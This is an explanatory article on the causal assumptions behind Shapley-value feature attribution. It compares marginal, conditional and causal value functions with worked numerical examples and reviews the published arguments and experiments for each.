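# Causal assumptions in feature attribution: from independent inputs to a full causal model

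## What a feature attribution computes, and the causal terms it needs

Feature attribution explains one output of a predictive model by giving each input a number for how much it contributed. Data scientists use it mostly on models too complex to understand by reading them, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) count 24 algorithms, all based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. They trace part of the demand for explanations to regulation, such as the adverse action notices under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

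Scoring one input requires an assumption about what happens to the other inputs when that one changes. This assumption is causal, even when the user doesn't notice making it.

### The prediction and the outcome

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who takes a blood glucose test for diabetes after eating breakfast, against the doctor's instructions. Suppose a hospital has trained a model f on earlier patients to estimate the probability of diabetes from two inputs, the glucose reading and the carbohydrates in the breakfast. Let x be this patient's values for the two inputs. The prediction f(x) is the model's estimated probability that the patient has diabetes, and the outcome Y is whether the patient has it.

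Explaining why a model predicts diabetes is different from explaining why the patient has it. Entering a lower glucose reading reduces the model's output f(x) but leaves the patient just as ill, because diabetes raises glucose and the reading is only a symptom. An accurate explanation of the prediction can therefore be useless for explaining the disease.

Notation varies between papers, so readers comparing formulas have to check whether Y means the model's output or the real-world outcome. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use Y for the model's output and explain in a footnote that they do not mean a property of the external world. Martin and Haufe use Y for the disease itself.

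### Dividing up a prediction

An attribution starts from the average prediction over all patients, f₀, and divides the distance from there to f(x) among the n inputs:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i$$

Here φᵢ is the attribution of input i. If the average prediction is 0.15 and this patient's is 0.60, the attributions for glucose and breakfast must add up to 0.45. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) starts from this requirement and calls it sensible for any attribution method.

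Multiplying each input of a linear model by its coefficient gives attributions that depend on how the inputs are coded. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model that takes height, weight and gender as inputs. If the modeller codes men as 0, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0. If the modeller codes men as 1 and adjusts the model to match, it gets −10, although the prediction for the same man hasn't changed. This happens because multiplying by the coefficient compares the input with zero, and the coding determines what zero means. Measuring each input from its average removes this dependence.

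Nonlinear models add a difficulty because what one input adds depends on which others are already in place. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley solved a problem with this structure in 1953. Chen and colleagues explain his solution with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. The profit when exactly the set S of employees comes to work is v(S). If the staff arrive one at a time, each employee is paid the rise in profit when they arrive, averaged over all possible orders of arrival.

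For a model, the inputs take the place of the employees, and the value function v(S) becomes the expected prediction when one fixes only the inputs in S at their actual values. The Shapley value of input i is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the set of all inputs and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction looks forbidding, but it's just the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S come before i.

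With two inputs there are only two orders to average:

- Input 1 first: input 1 gets v({1}) − v(∅), then input 2 gets v({1,2}) − v({1}).
- Input 2 first: input 2 gets v({2}) − v(∅), then input 1 gets v({1,2}) − v({2}).

So φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})], and φ₂ is the same with the labels swapped. Within each order, the middle term cancels, so the two contributions add up to v({1,2}) − v(∅), which is f(x) − f₀.

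The Shapley value has four properties:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Null player: an input that never changes v, whatever else one has already fixed, gets zero.
- Symmetry: two inputs that always change v by the same amount get the same attribution.

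Shapley proved that no other rule has all four properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a short version of the argument. Once v(∅) is set to zero, any value function is a weighted sum of simple ones, each of which equals 1 when every input in a particular group is present and 0 otherwise. For each simple function, the null player property gives 0 to inputs outside the group, while symmetry and efficiency split the 1 equally among those inside it. Linearity then determines the attributions for the full value function.

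This is a strong result about v, but Chen and colleagues warn against mistaking it for a result about f. The null player property does not guarantee zero credit for an input that f never uses. If fixing that input changes what we expect the other inputs to be, it also changes v, so the input can receive some of the credit.

### What the formula leaves open

As long as v averages over the data, its two ends are settled. With nothing fixed, v(∅) is the average prediction, and with everything fixed, v(N) is f(x). For two inputs, a little rearranging gives

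$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(x) - f_0\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

and φ₂ has a minus sign before the second bracket. Each input starts with half the total. Everything that favours one over the other comes from v({1}) and v({2}), the expected predictions with one input fixed and the other left open. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ − 2 of these in-between values. (Computing them all gets expensive quickly: Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at around 20 inputs, beyond which one has to approximate, for example by sampling orders.)

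But f alone does not determine these values. The hospital's model needs a number for each of its two inputs, so it can't run on glucose alone. "Machine learning models are not coalitional games by default", as Chen and colleagues put it. We need a rule for filling in the unfixed inputs. The rule could insert a standard value, draw from the whole population (the marginal rule), draw from the patients who share the fixed values (the conditional rule), or draw the values the unfixed inputs would take if somebody had set the fixed ones from outside.

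Even the choice of standard values can change an attribution. Sarpong and Commey take the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). If the standard values are (0, 0), neither input raises the output without the other, so each gets ½. If they are (1, 0), the first input already has its standard value, so it gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both attributions are correct, but they compare the point with different standard values. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), a paper on how researchers test these methods, makes the general point that its definitions of v are not interchangeable, because they encode assumptions about the process that generated the data.

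The breakfast example shows why some of those assumptions are causal. If we fix a large breakfast and leave glucose open, drawing the glucose reading from the whole population assumes that breakfast has no effect on glucose, whereas a patient who ate that much would tend to have a higher reading. If we instead fix a high reading and leave breakfast open, patients with such readings did tend to eat more, but raising someone's glucose at noon would not change what they ate at eight. The correlation between the two inputs is the same in both cases, but whether the open input should change with the fixed one depends on which causes the other.

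### Causal graphs, mechanisms and interventions

The standard vocabulary for such questions owes much to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces it with a gas grill. The gas level depends on whether someone has connected the gas and on where the knob stands. The flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether the meat is on the grill. Draw an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects and the result is a causal graph. (Apart from a few special cases, these graphs have no cycles: no variable is its own cause, however long the route.)

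A mechanism is the function that produces a variable from its direct causes. The flame's mechanism is gas level times igniter, where the igniter is 1 if somebody presses it and 0 if not. The graph shows that the flame depends on both but not that they multiply, so readers can't tell from it that there is no flame without a spark.

Outside of textbook grills, mechanisms also contain noise, which stands for every influence that the modeller left out. Martin and Haufe give blood glucose the mechanism

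$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where C is the carbohydrate intake, Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. They also specify that 15% of patients have diabetes and that breakfasts average 60 with a standard deviation of 25. A causal graph together with every mechanism and the distribution of the noise makes up a structural causal model, or SCM. Whoever has one can simulate as many patients as they like, and can also simulate what would happen if something were different.

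The notation do(X = x) stands for a change of that kind, in which somebody sets X to the value x from outside. To work out the consequences, one replaces the mechanism for X with the constant x and leaves all the other mechanisms alone. On the graph, this cuts the arrows into X. Suppose the grill is on high and the meat is coming out well done. If somebody then forces the flame to low by some means other than the gas level, the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays where it was, because the effects of an intervention follow only the direction of the arrows.

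Observation is different, because information also travels up them. A cook who merely sees a low flame can infer that the knob is probably on low. The classic illustration is the barometer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses at some length. Air pressure affects both the barometer reading and the chance of a storm, and the reading has no effect on the weather. Anyone who observes a low reading should expect a storm. Anyone who moves the needle to "low" by hand has learned nothing about the weather and changed nothing about it:

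- P(storm | reading = low) is higher than P(storm).
- P(storm | do(reading = low)) equals P(storm).

The second line holds only if the needle's setting is independent of the air pressure. If the experimenter first checks the pressure and then moves the needle to match, the needle will still predict storms. The encyclopedia therefore suggests letting a randomising device choose the position.

Air pressure is a confounder here, meaning a common cause of two variables. It makes them move together although neither affects the other. Variables that share a confounder can also affect each other, which makes it harder to separate the reasons they move together. Confounders are a problem mainly because they are often unmeasured.

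A collider is the reverse, a variable with two causes. In Martin and Haufe's example, breakfast and diabetes both raise glucose but are unrelated across the population. Among patients with the same high glucose reading, those who ate a lot are less likely to have diabetes, because the breakfast already accounts for the reading. Holding a collider at an observed value creates an association between its causes. At a given glucose reading, a good model will therefore correctly lower its predicted risk of diabetes for a patient who reports a heavier breakfast, even though eating more breakfast doesn't prevent diabetes.

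### How much causal knowledge a user can have

In general, observational data don't settle which causal story is the true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two systems of equations for the same three variables that imply exactly the same correlations. In one of them, intervening on the second variable changes the third, and in the other it doesn't. The difference has to come from experiments or background knowledge, or else somebody has to assume it. From weakest to strongest, a user might have:

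1. No causal knowledge. The hospital has its model and a table of past patients.
2. A partial order of the inputs. Breakfast came before the blood test, so it may have affected the reading and the reading can't have affected it. Whether it did can stay open, and so can the order within a group of inputs.
3. A full graph of the inputs. This commits the user to an arrow from breakfast to glucose, and to a view on whether the two share an unmeasured common cause.
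4. A graph that includes Y. There is now an arrow from diabetes to glucose too, which marks the reading as a symptom of the outcome.
5. A full SCM. On top of the arrows the user knows the 0.4, the 40 and the spread of the noise.

The methods below are ordered along this scale. Chen and colleagues consider causal graphs unknown in the vast majority of applications, and mainly for that reason they recommend methods that don't need one. A full SCM, at the top of the scale, presents a different difficulty, because someone who had one for the breakfast example could calculate the probability of diabetes directly from it, without f.

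## Why the causal relations among the inputs change the explanation

Heskes and colleagues use an example small enough to work out by hand, and it becomes easier still with numbers. A model f has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, both measured from their averages, so each has mean zero. The inputs are correlated: among cases with X₁ = x₁, the average of X₂ is 0.5·x₁. The model is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_2$$

so it doesn't use X₁ at all. The case to explain has x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3. The prediction is 6 and the average prediction is 0, so an attribution has to divide 6 between the two inputs.

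It's tempting to give all 6 to X₂ and stop there. Whether that is a good explanation depends on why the inputs are correlated.

### Four graphs for the same data

Heskes and colleagues consider four possible reasons:

- Chain (X₁ → X₂). X₁ is the season, X₂ is the temperature, and the model predicts bike rentals. The season affects the temperature.
- Fork (X₂ → X₁). Now X₂ is the season, X₁ is the temperature, and the model predicts hotel occupancy. The name comes from the two arrows that leave X₂, one to X₁ and one to the prediction.
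- Hidden confounder. X₁ is obesity, X₂ is sleep apnoea (a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep), and the model predicts hours of sleep. An unmeasured genetic predisposition raises both, and neither affects the other.
- Mutual influence. The variables are the same as in the previous case, but obesity worsens apnoea and apnoea worsens obesity. This graph has a cycle.

All four graphs can produce the same data. Suppose both inputs follow a normal distribution with variance 16. In the chain, X₂ is 0.5·X₁ plus noise with variance 12. In the fork, X₁ is 0.5·X₂ plus noise with variance 12. With a hidden confounder, each input is the confounder, with variance 8, plus its own noise, also with variance 8. The correlation is 0.5 in every case, and even a million rows of this table would not be enough to tell which graph produced them.

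### What happens when somebody sets X₁ to 4

Since f uses only X₂, the expected prediction under do(X₁ = 4) is twice the average of X₂ under that intervention.

| Graph | What do(X₁ = 4) does to X₂ | Average of X₂ | Expected prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | The mechanism for X₂ now has 4 as its input | 2 | 4 |
| Fork | Nothing, because the intervention cuts the arrow from X₂ to X₁ | 0 | 0 |
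| Hidden confounder | Nothing, because the intervention cuts the arrow from the confounder to X₁ | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual influence | X₂ settles where it usually is when X₁ is 4 | 2 | 4 |

If we merely observe that X₁ is 4, the expected prediction is 4 in every row. The rows differ only when somebody intervenes.

The last row needs an extra assumption. Heskes and colleagues treat mutual influence as a process that has reached equilibrium, in which holding X₁ at 4 has the same effect on X₂ as observing X₁ at 4. One could instead write two simultaneous equations, X₁ = a·X₂ + U₁ and X₂ = a·X₁ + U₂, with independent noise of equal variance. To match the correlation, a has to be about 0.27, and setting X₁ to 4 then gives an expected prediction of about 2.1. So a user who knows only that two inputs affect each other still has to choose how to model that influence.

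All four rows use the same model and the same data, so whether the answer is 4 or 0 depends only on the graph. This matters for attribution because the expected prediction with X₁ fixed is v({1}), one of the two in-between values that determine how a Shapley value divides the 6. Any method that defines v by intervention will therefore give different scores under different graphs.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, concludes that when the user supplies no causal graph, the method relies on an implicit assumption instead. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider it a significant limitation that the scores are so sensitive to how much causal knowledge the user supplies. Leaving out the graph hides this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

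Causal relations among the inputs can change the explanation even when the inputs are uncorrelated. *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) gives an example with two inputs that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an output equal to their product. It scores an input from 0 to 1 by redrawing that input's own noise and measuring how much the output varies. If the inputs are two separate coin flips, both score 1, because redrawing either one makes the product completely random again. If instead the first input is a coin flip and the second is the first multiplied by another coin flip, the inputs are still uncorrelated and the data look the same. But the first input now appears twice in the product and cancels out, so it scores 0 and the second scores 1. If the second input causes the first instead, the scores swap.

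### Direct and indirect effects

In the chain, setting X₁ to 4 raises the expected prediction by 4 even though f doesn't use X₁. The whole effect goes through X₂. An input's direct effect is the part that comes from the model using that input's own value, and its indirect effect is the part that passes through other inputs.

Heskes and colleagues separate the two by adding and subtracting one term. If we fix X₁ first, the total effect is

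$$\mathbb{E}[f(4, X_2) \mid do(X_1 = 4)] - \mathbb{E}[f(X_1, X_2)]$$

and it splits into

$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}[f(4, X_2)] - \mathbb{E}[f(X_1, X_2)]$$

$$\text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}[f(4, X_2) \mid do(X_1 = 4)] - \mathbb{E}[f(4, X_2)]$$

The term that appears in both lines, E[f(4, X₂)], is the average prediction when we type 4 into the first slot but draw X₂ from its usual distribution, as if nothing had happened to it. In the chain this gives a direct effect of 0 − 0 = 0 and an indirect effect of 4 − 0 = 4. In the fork and with the hidden confounder, both are 0. (When other inputs are already fixed, the same do() for those inputs goes into every term.)

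If a model used both inputs, say f = x₁ + 2x₂, X₁ would have a direct effect of 4 under every graph. Under the chain, X₁ would also have an indirect effect of 4, for a total of 8.

When the inputs interact, the split between direct and indirect effects can depend on the order of the changes. Take f = x₁·x₂ in the chain and move X₁ from 0 to 4, which moves the average of X₂ from 0 to 2. The expected prediction rises from 0 to 8. If we first set x₁ to 4 in the model and leave the distribution of X₂ as it was, the expected prediction stays at 0. Updating X₂ then adds 8, so the effect is all indirect. If we update X₂ first, the 8 is added when we change x₁, so the effect is all direct. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) writes out both versions, and Heskes and colleagues use the first.

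Measuring both parts from the same starting point makes both 0, so they no longer add up to 8. A theorem in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) gives the total as the indirect effect of the change minus the direct effect of the reverse change, which here is 0 − (−8) = 8. For linear models, every version gives the same split.

The chain also lets us divide the value of X₂ itself. When x₁ = 4, we expect X₂ to be 2. Its actual value is 3, so the season accounts for 2 and unusual warmth for the time of year accounts for the remaining 1. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of the same shape and likewise separates the effect of X₂'s own variation on the prediction from the influence of X₁ that X₂ transmits.

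Heskes and colleagues give an example using bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13 °C, and their model predicted similar numbers of rentals, 6117 and 6241. Both the temperature and the number of rentals are low for October but high for December. Most people would explain the two predictions differently, but an explanation that treats season and temperature as unrelated is nearly the same for both days.

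### An input and its copy

The extreme case of correlation is two inputs that are always equal. Knowing which input caused the other can justify an uneven split of the credit, but without that information it's hard to argue for anything other than an even one. Gao and Zhao give two examples. In the first, the inputs are the contents of two identical videos on an online platform, and all the credit should go to the original because the other is an unauthorised copy. In the second, a weather model produces a forecast and a television presenter reads it out. The two forecasts always agree, but the presenter can't forecast the weather.

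The symmetry property of the Shapley value requires an input and its copy to receive equal credit if v depends only on the information they carry. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, take this as a reason to drop symmetry. They argue that a user who knows one input determines the other may want to give all the credit to the cause.

Copies also change the scores of other inputs. Kumar and colleagues derive formulas for the effect of adding a redundant copy C of an input B. For example, suppose A and B are independent with mean zero, the model is f = A·B, and both inputs equal 1. The conditional rule samples the unfixed inputs from their distribution given the fixed ones. Under this rule, fixing either input alone leaves the expected prediction at 0, while fixing both raises it to 1, so each input gets a score of ½ before C is added.

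Adding C raises A's score to ⅔, because A gets the full 1 whenever B or C comes before it, which happens in two thirds of the orders. B and C get ⅙ each. Neither A nor the predictions have changed. Kumar and colleagues point out that this could affect a fairness audit. If B is a sensitive attribute and C is an innocuous one that matches it perfectly, two auditors who disagree about whether to count C will report different numbers. A user who knows that C is a copy of B has a reason to leave C out, but that reason comes from the causal graph.

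### Who needs the graph

People who plan to act on an input most need to know how the inputs affect one another. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes a loan applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The bank's model adds the salary to five times the balance and grants the loan if the total reaches $225,000. Her total is $200,000. If her salary doesn't affect her balance, she needs a raise of $25,000. But if she saves 30% of her salary, each extra dollar of pay adds $1 to the total directly and $1.50 through her savings, so a raise of $10,000 is enough.

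Ignoring the graph can also make advice fail completely. In another of their examples, a farming team moves a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield at higher elevation. The move also lowers the temperature by about 1 °C per 100 metres, so the predicted yield may end up unchanged. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing the recommended inputs generally produces the planned combination of values only if those inputs affect no other inputs.

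An experiment on real loans seems to favor ignoring the relations among the inputs, but it measured only direct effects. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a model to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by attribution and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. Rankings from the marginal rule, which ignores relations among the inputs, reduced the predicted risk far more than rankings from the conditional rule. Because the researchers changed each input in the data and left the others as they were, the result is good evidence about editing an application form but much weaker evidence about getting a raise, which may change other inputs too.

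The causal graph also matters for assigning responsibility. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Sex got a fairly small score when they treated all inputs alike, but the largest score of any input when they placed sex, age, race and native country before the rest in the causal order. They attribute this to sex predicting marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model then uses.

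There is a long-running dispute, which Kumar and colleagues call the "indirect influence" debate, over whether an input should get credit for influence of this kind. One side wants explanations to expose proxies such as neighbourhood, which lenders used as a stand-in for race in redlining. The other side finds it paradoxical to credit an input that the model doesn't use. Separating direct from indirect effects partly resolves the dispute, because it gives each side the measure it wants. But indirect effects don't capture every proxy. If two inputs are correlated only through a hidden confounder, neither has an indirect effect through the other, yet one may still serve as a stand-in for the other.

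Someone who only wants to check which inputs the code uses doesn't need the causal graph. If we change the first input of f = 2x₂ and hold the second fixed, the output stays the same under all four graphs. Sarpong and Commey call the marginal rule the natural choice for debugging, and Rozenfeld prefers it to the conditional rule in general. A programmer who saw the indirect effect of 4 in the chain would waste time looking for a line of code that doesn't exist.

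## Methods that use no causal graph: marginal and conditional averaging

The marginal and conditional rules for the value function v(S) require only the model f and a table of past cases, so a user can apply them without causal knowledge. The rules differ in which past cases supply the values of the open inputs.

### Two ways to fill in the open inputs

Write x_S for the actual values of the fixed inputs and X_S̄ for the open inputs, which vary from case to case. The marginal rule is

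$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

and the conditional rule is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The bar in the second formula restricts the average to cases in which the fixed inputs really had the values x_S.

One can estimate the marginal version by sampling:

1. Pick a past case at random.
2. Overwrite its values for the inputs in S with those of the case to explain.
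3. Run f on the result.
4. Repeat many times and average the outputs.

For the conditional version, pick only from past cases that already match x_S, which leaves nothing to overwrite.

Suppose a hospital patient's breakfast has a carbohydrate value of 110 in the earlier equation for blood glucose. Under that equation, glucose readings average 115 among all patients and 135 among those who ate that much. The marginal rule combines the large breakfast with readings that average 115, while the conditional rule uses readings that average 135.

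In each draw, the marginal rule takes all the open values from one past case, so it preserves the correlations among the open inputs and breaks only those between open and fixed inputs. If the inputs are independent, there are no correlations to break, and the two rules agree. Sarpong and Commey note that the rules yield different Shapley values in all other cases.

In the running example, where f = 2x₂, x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, they differ in one number:

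| Rule | v({1}) | v({2}) | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Conditional | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

For v({1}), the 0 is the expected prediction when we set the first input of f to 4, and the 4 is the expected prediction when we observe that X₁ is 4. Both rows are the same under all four graphs because the rules use only the data and f.

### How SHAP came to have two rules

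Most users meet these rules through SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, which is both a method and a software package. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, defined SHAP values with the conditional rule. Computing the conditional average exactly is difficult, so they offered two optional simplifications:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})] \;\approx\; f(x_S, \mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}])$$

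The first simplification assumes that the inputs are independent, which turns the conditional rule into the marginal one. The second also assumes that the model is linear, so a single run with the open inputs set to their average values is enough.

Kernel SHAP, the algorithm they introduced for arbitrary models, uses the first simplification. It samples sets S, estimates v(S) for each with the marginal rule, and then recovers all the Shapley values at once from a weighted linear regression. So the paper defines one quantity and the algorithm computes another. Kumar and colleagues point out the same mismatch in an older method, Shapley sampling values. (Quantitative Input Influence, a method from 2016, broke the correlations on purpose.)

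This mismatch can be repaired in two ways. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, kept the definition and tried to compute it better. They argue that independent inputs are very rare in real data and that explanations which assume independence can be very wrong, even for a linear model. Janzing and colleagues argue instead that the "approximation" was the right quantity and that the definition should change to match it.

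### The argument from typed-in numbers

Janzing and colleagues begin by separating two things that normally have the same value. One is the real feature, such as the glucose in a patient's blood. The other is the number that somebody types into the model. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. The typed-in numbers cause the output, because f computes the output from them. They don't cause one another: editing the breakfast field leaves the glucose field as it was. The fields are correlated only because they copy real features that are correlated.
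2. Setting a field with do() cuts the arrow from the real feature to that field. The other fields go on copying their real features, which nobody has touched, so they keep their usual joint distribution.
3. The expected output under this intervention is therefore the average of f with the chosen fields at x_S and the rest drawn from their usual distribution.

In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

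and the right-hand side is the marginal rule. The only causal knowledge this takes is that the inputs determine the output. The real features can affect each other in any way, or share any number of hidden causes, without changing the result.

To show what goes wrong otherwise, they use a model that ignores one of its inputs. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where X₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and X₂ is an exact copy of it. The average prediction is ½. Under the conditional rule, fixing X₂ reveals X₁, so v({2}) = x₁ and the unused input gets

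$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(x_1 - x_1\bigr) = \frac{x_1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}$$

When x₁ = 1, this is ¼, half of the total. Under the marginal rule, fixing X₂ does not change the distribution of X₁, so v({2}) stays at ½, X₂ gets 0 and X₁ gets the whole total.

The steps of the argument are sound, but the conclusion depends on choosing to intervene on the numbers typed into the model. In the bike-rental version of the running example, this intervention captures the season's direct effect, which is 0, and leaves out its indirect effect through the temperature. Janzing and colleagues say they are not concerned with causal relations outside the computer. Their argument therefore supports the marginal rule for questions about how f responds to its inputs. A third rule, the causal Shapley value, addresses questions about changes in the world. It applies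 do() to the real features, which requires a causal graph.

### What "interventional SHAP" means

Because of this result, many papers call the marginal rule "interventional" and the conditional rule "observational". *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) defines interventional SHAP values with the marginal average and cites Janzing and colleagues for the definition. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues even write the marginal rule as E[f(x) | do(S)].

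The word "interventional" refers only to interventions on the model's input fields, so it misleads readers who take do() to refer to the world. In the running example, the interventional SHAP value of the season is 0, and a reader could easily conclude that a different season would leave the predicted number of rentals unchanged. That conclusion is false if the season affects the temperature.

TreeSHAP, the fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, is another source of confusion. It originally approximated the conditional rule, using the training cases that reach each leaf of a tree. Janzing and colleagues mention in a footnote that the developers have since changed the SHAP package's tree explainer to the marginal rule. Two analysts who both report "TreeSHAP values" may therefore have used different rules, depending on the version or the settings.

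### Two sets of tests with opposite winners

Janzing and colleagues also compared the rules numerically, using linear models

$$f(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$$

The simulations used Gaussian data with either 3 or 10 inputs. The correlations and most of the coefficients were drawn at random, but one coefficient was set to zero in the 3-input model and three in the 10-input model. The 3-input experiment had 1,000 runs.

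They then used real data from smartphone motion sensors, with 10,299 samples and 561 features. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and computed attributions for a randomly chosen case. They used software by Aas and colleagues for the conditional rule. In all these experiments, the marginal scores had smaller errors.

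But they measured error as distance from the true attribution, which they defined for input j as αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), the same value the marginal rule gives. In a linear model, fixing input j under the marginal rule replaces its average with its actual value and leaves every other term unchanged. This changes v by αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) regardless of which inputs are already fixed, so the Shapley value is also αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]). Any difference between the two rules therefore counted as an error in the conditional rule, while the marginal rule could be wrong only through sampling error.

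The reason given for this definition is that its terms add up to f(x) − E[f(X)]. But the conditional scores add up to the same total, as all Shapley values do, so we can't use the sum to decide which division is right.

Aas and colleagues ran tests that assume the opposite, that the conditional Shapley values are correct. They acknowledge that explanations generally have no ground truth, and they simulate data so that they can compute these values, which they call "the true Shapley values". With three Gaussian inputs and a linear model, standard Kernel SHAP did worse than all of their alternatives once the correlation exceeded 0.05. With ten inputs from a skewed distribution and a tree-based model, the average error was 1.182 for Kernel SHAP and 1.181 for TreeSHAP, against 0.199 for their best method.

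Both teams tested linear models with three correlated Gaussian inputs, and each found that its preferred rule was more accurate. These experiments can't show which rule to use. The Norwegian team's tests are useful to someone who has already chosen the conditional rule, because they compare ways of estimating it.

The choice can reverse the direction of a score in practice. Aas and colleagues explained predictions from a mortgage default model with 28 inputs, sorted into twelve groups of correlated inputs. For one customer, their method gave one group the largest score towards default, while Kernel SHAP gave the same group the largest score away from default.

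### What the marginal rule costs

Overwriting some of a past case's values can produce a case that could never occur. Rozenfeld mentions a model whose inputs include age and whether the person has a driving licence. Fixing the age at 12 and drawing the licence value from the whole population produces many twelve-year-olds with licences. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which nearly every draw is impossible. If a modeller adds a third input X₃ that always equals X₁ · X₂, then fixing X₁ and X₂ determines X₃, but the marginal rule draws X₃ without regard to their values.

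These off-support inputs are a problem because training gives a model no reason to behave sensibly on them, and its outputs there still go into the average. Suppose X₂ is again an exact copy of X₁, and compare two linear models:

$$f(x) = x_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x) = 11x_1 - 10x_2$$

Since the two inputs are always equal, f and g make the same prediction in every case that can occur. When both inputs are 1, the prediction is ½ above average. The marginal rule divides this ½ as (½, 0) for f but as (5.5, −5) for g. The values for g are large because the rule also runs g on the impossible inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), where it returns 11 and −10. The conditional rule gives (¼, ¼) for both models. Ordinary linear regression can produce coefficients like those of g when two inputs are nearly equal.

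Whether this counts against the marginal rule depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer would want to know that g has a coefficient of −10, because one faulty sensor could make the prediction very wrong. For a customer whose two inputs will always be equal, a score of −5 describes something that can't happen to her.

A dishonest modeller can also exploit off-support inputs. Kumar and colleagues describe 2020 work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on a protected attribute for realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic feature combinations that Kernel SHAP generates. The resulting explanations made the models look fair.

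Rozenfeld replies that off-support inputs are a practical problem, caused by sparse data or poor extrapolation, that users can often at least partly remedy. This is reasonable when the only problem is sparse data. It is less convincing when X₃ = X₁ · X₂, since new data will never include a case that violates the equation, and it doesn't help at all against a modeller who wants to deceive.

Another drawback of the marginal rule is that it leaves out indirect effects. Even when a model uses both inputs, the season gets credit only for its effect through its own field.

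In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) raise another objection to both rules. For example, suppose a model computes f = x₁ + x₂, where each input is 1 or 2, and we want to explain the case (2, 2). If X₁ is usually 2 and X₂ is usually 1, X₂ gets the higher score, although the model treats the two inputs identically and they have the same value. Janzing and colleagues reply that this makes sense because the score explains a deviation from the average, and the unusual value contributes more to that deviation. This seems right if the goal is to compare a case with the average, but Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to compare it with one chosen set of standard values.

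### What the conditional rule costs

The conditional rule credits unused inputs on ordinary data as well as in the copy example. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten inputs. The fitted model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, but the conditional rule gave non-zero scores to the other seven inputs as well. They worry that in a fairness audit, an auditor could conclude from such a score that a model depends on an attribute it never uses.

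Even supporters of the conditional rule seem uneasy about this. In an appendix, Aas and colleagues write that giving a non-zero score to a feature with no influence on the prediction "would be very odd". Yet two of their ten-input simulations include an input that doesn't affect the simulated outcome but is correlated with inputs that do. If a model ignores such an input, the conditional score they treat as true for that input is generally not zero. This isn't a formal contradiction, because the null player property concerns v and not f, but their description of the property in words fits the marginal rule better than the conditional rule.

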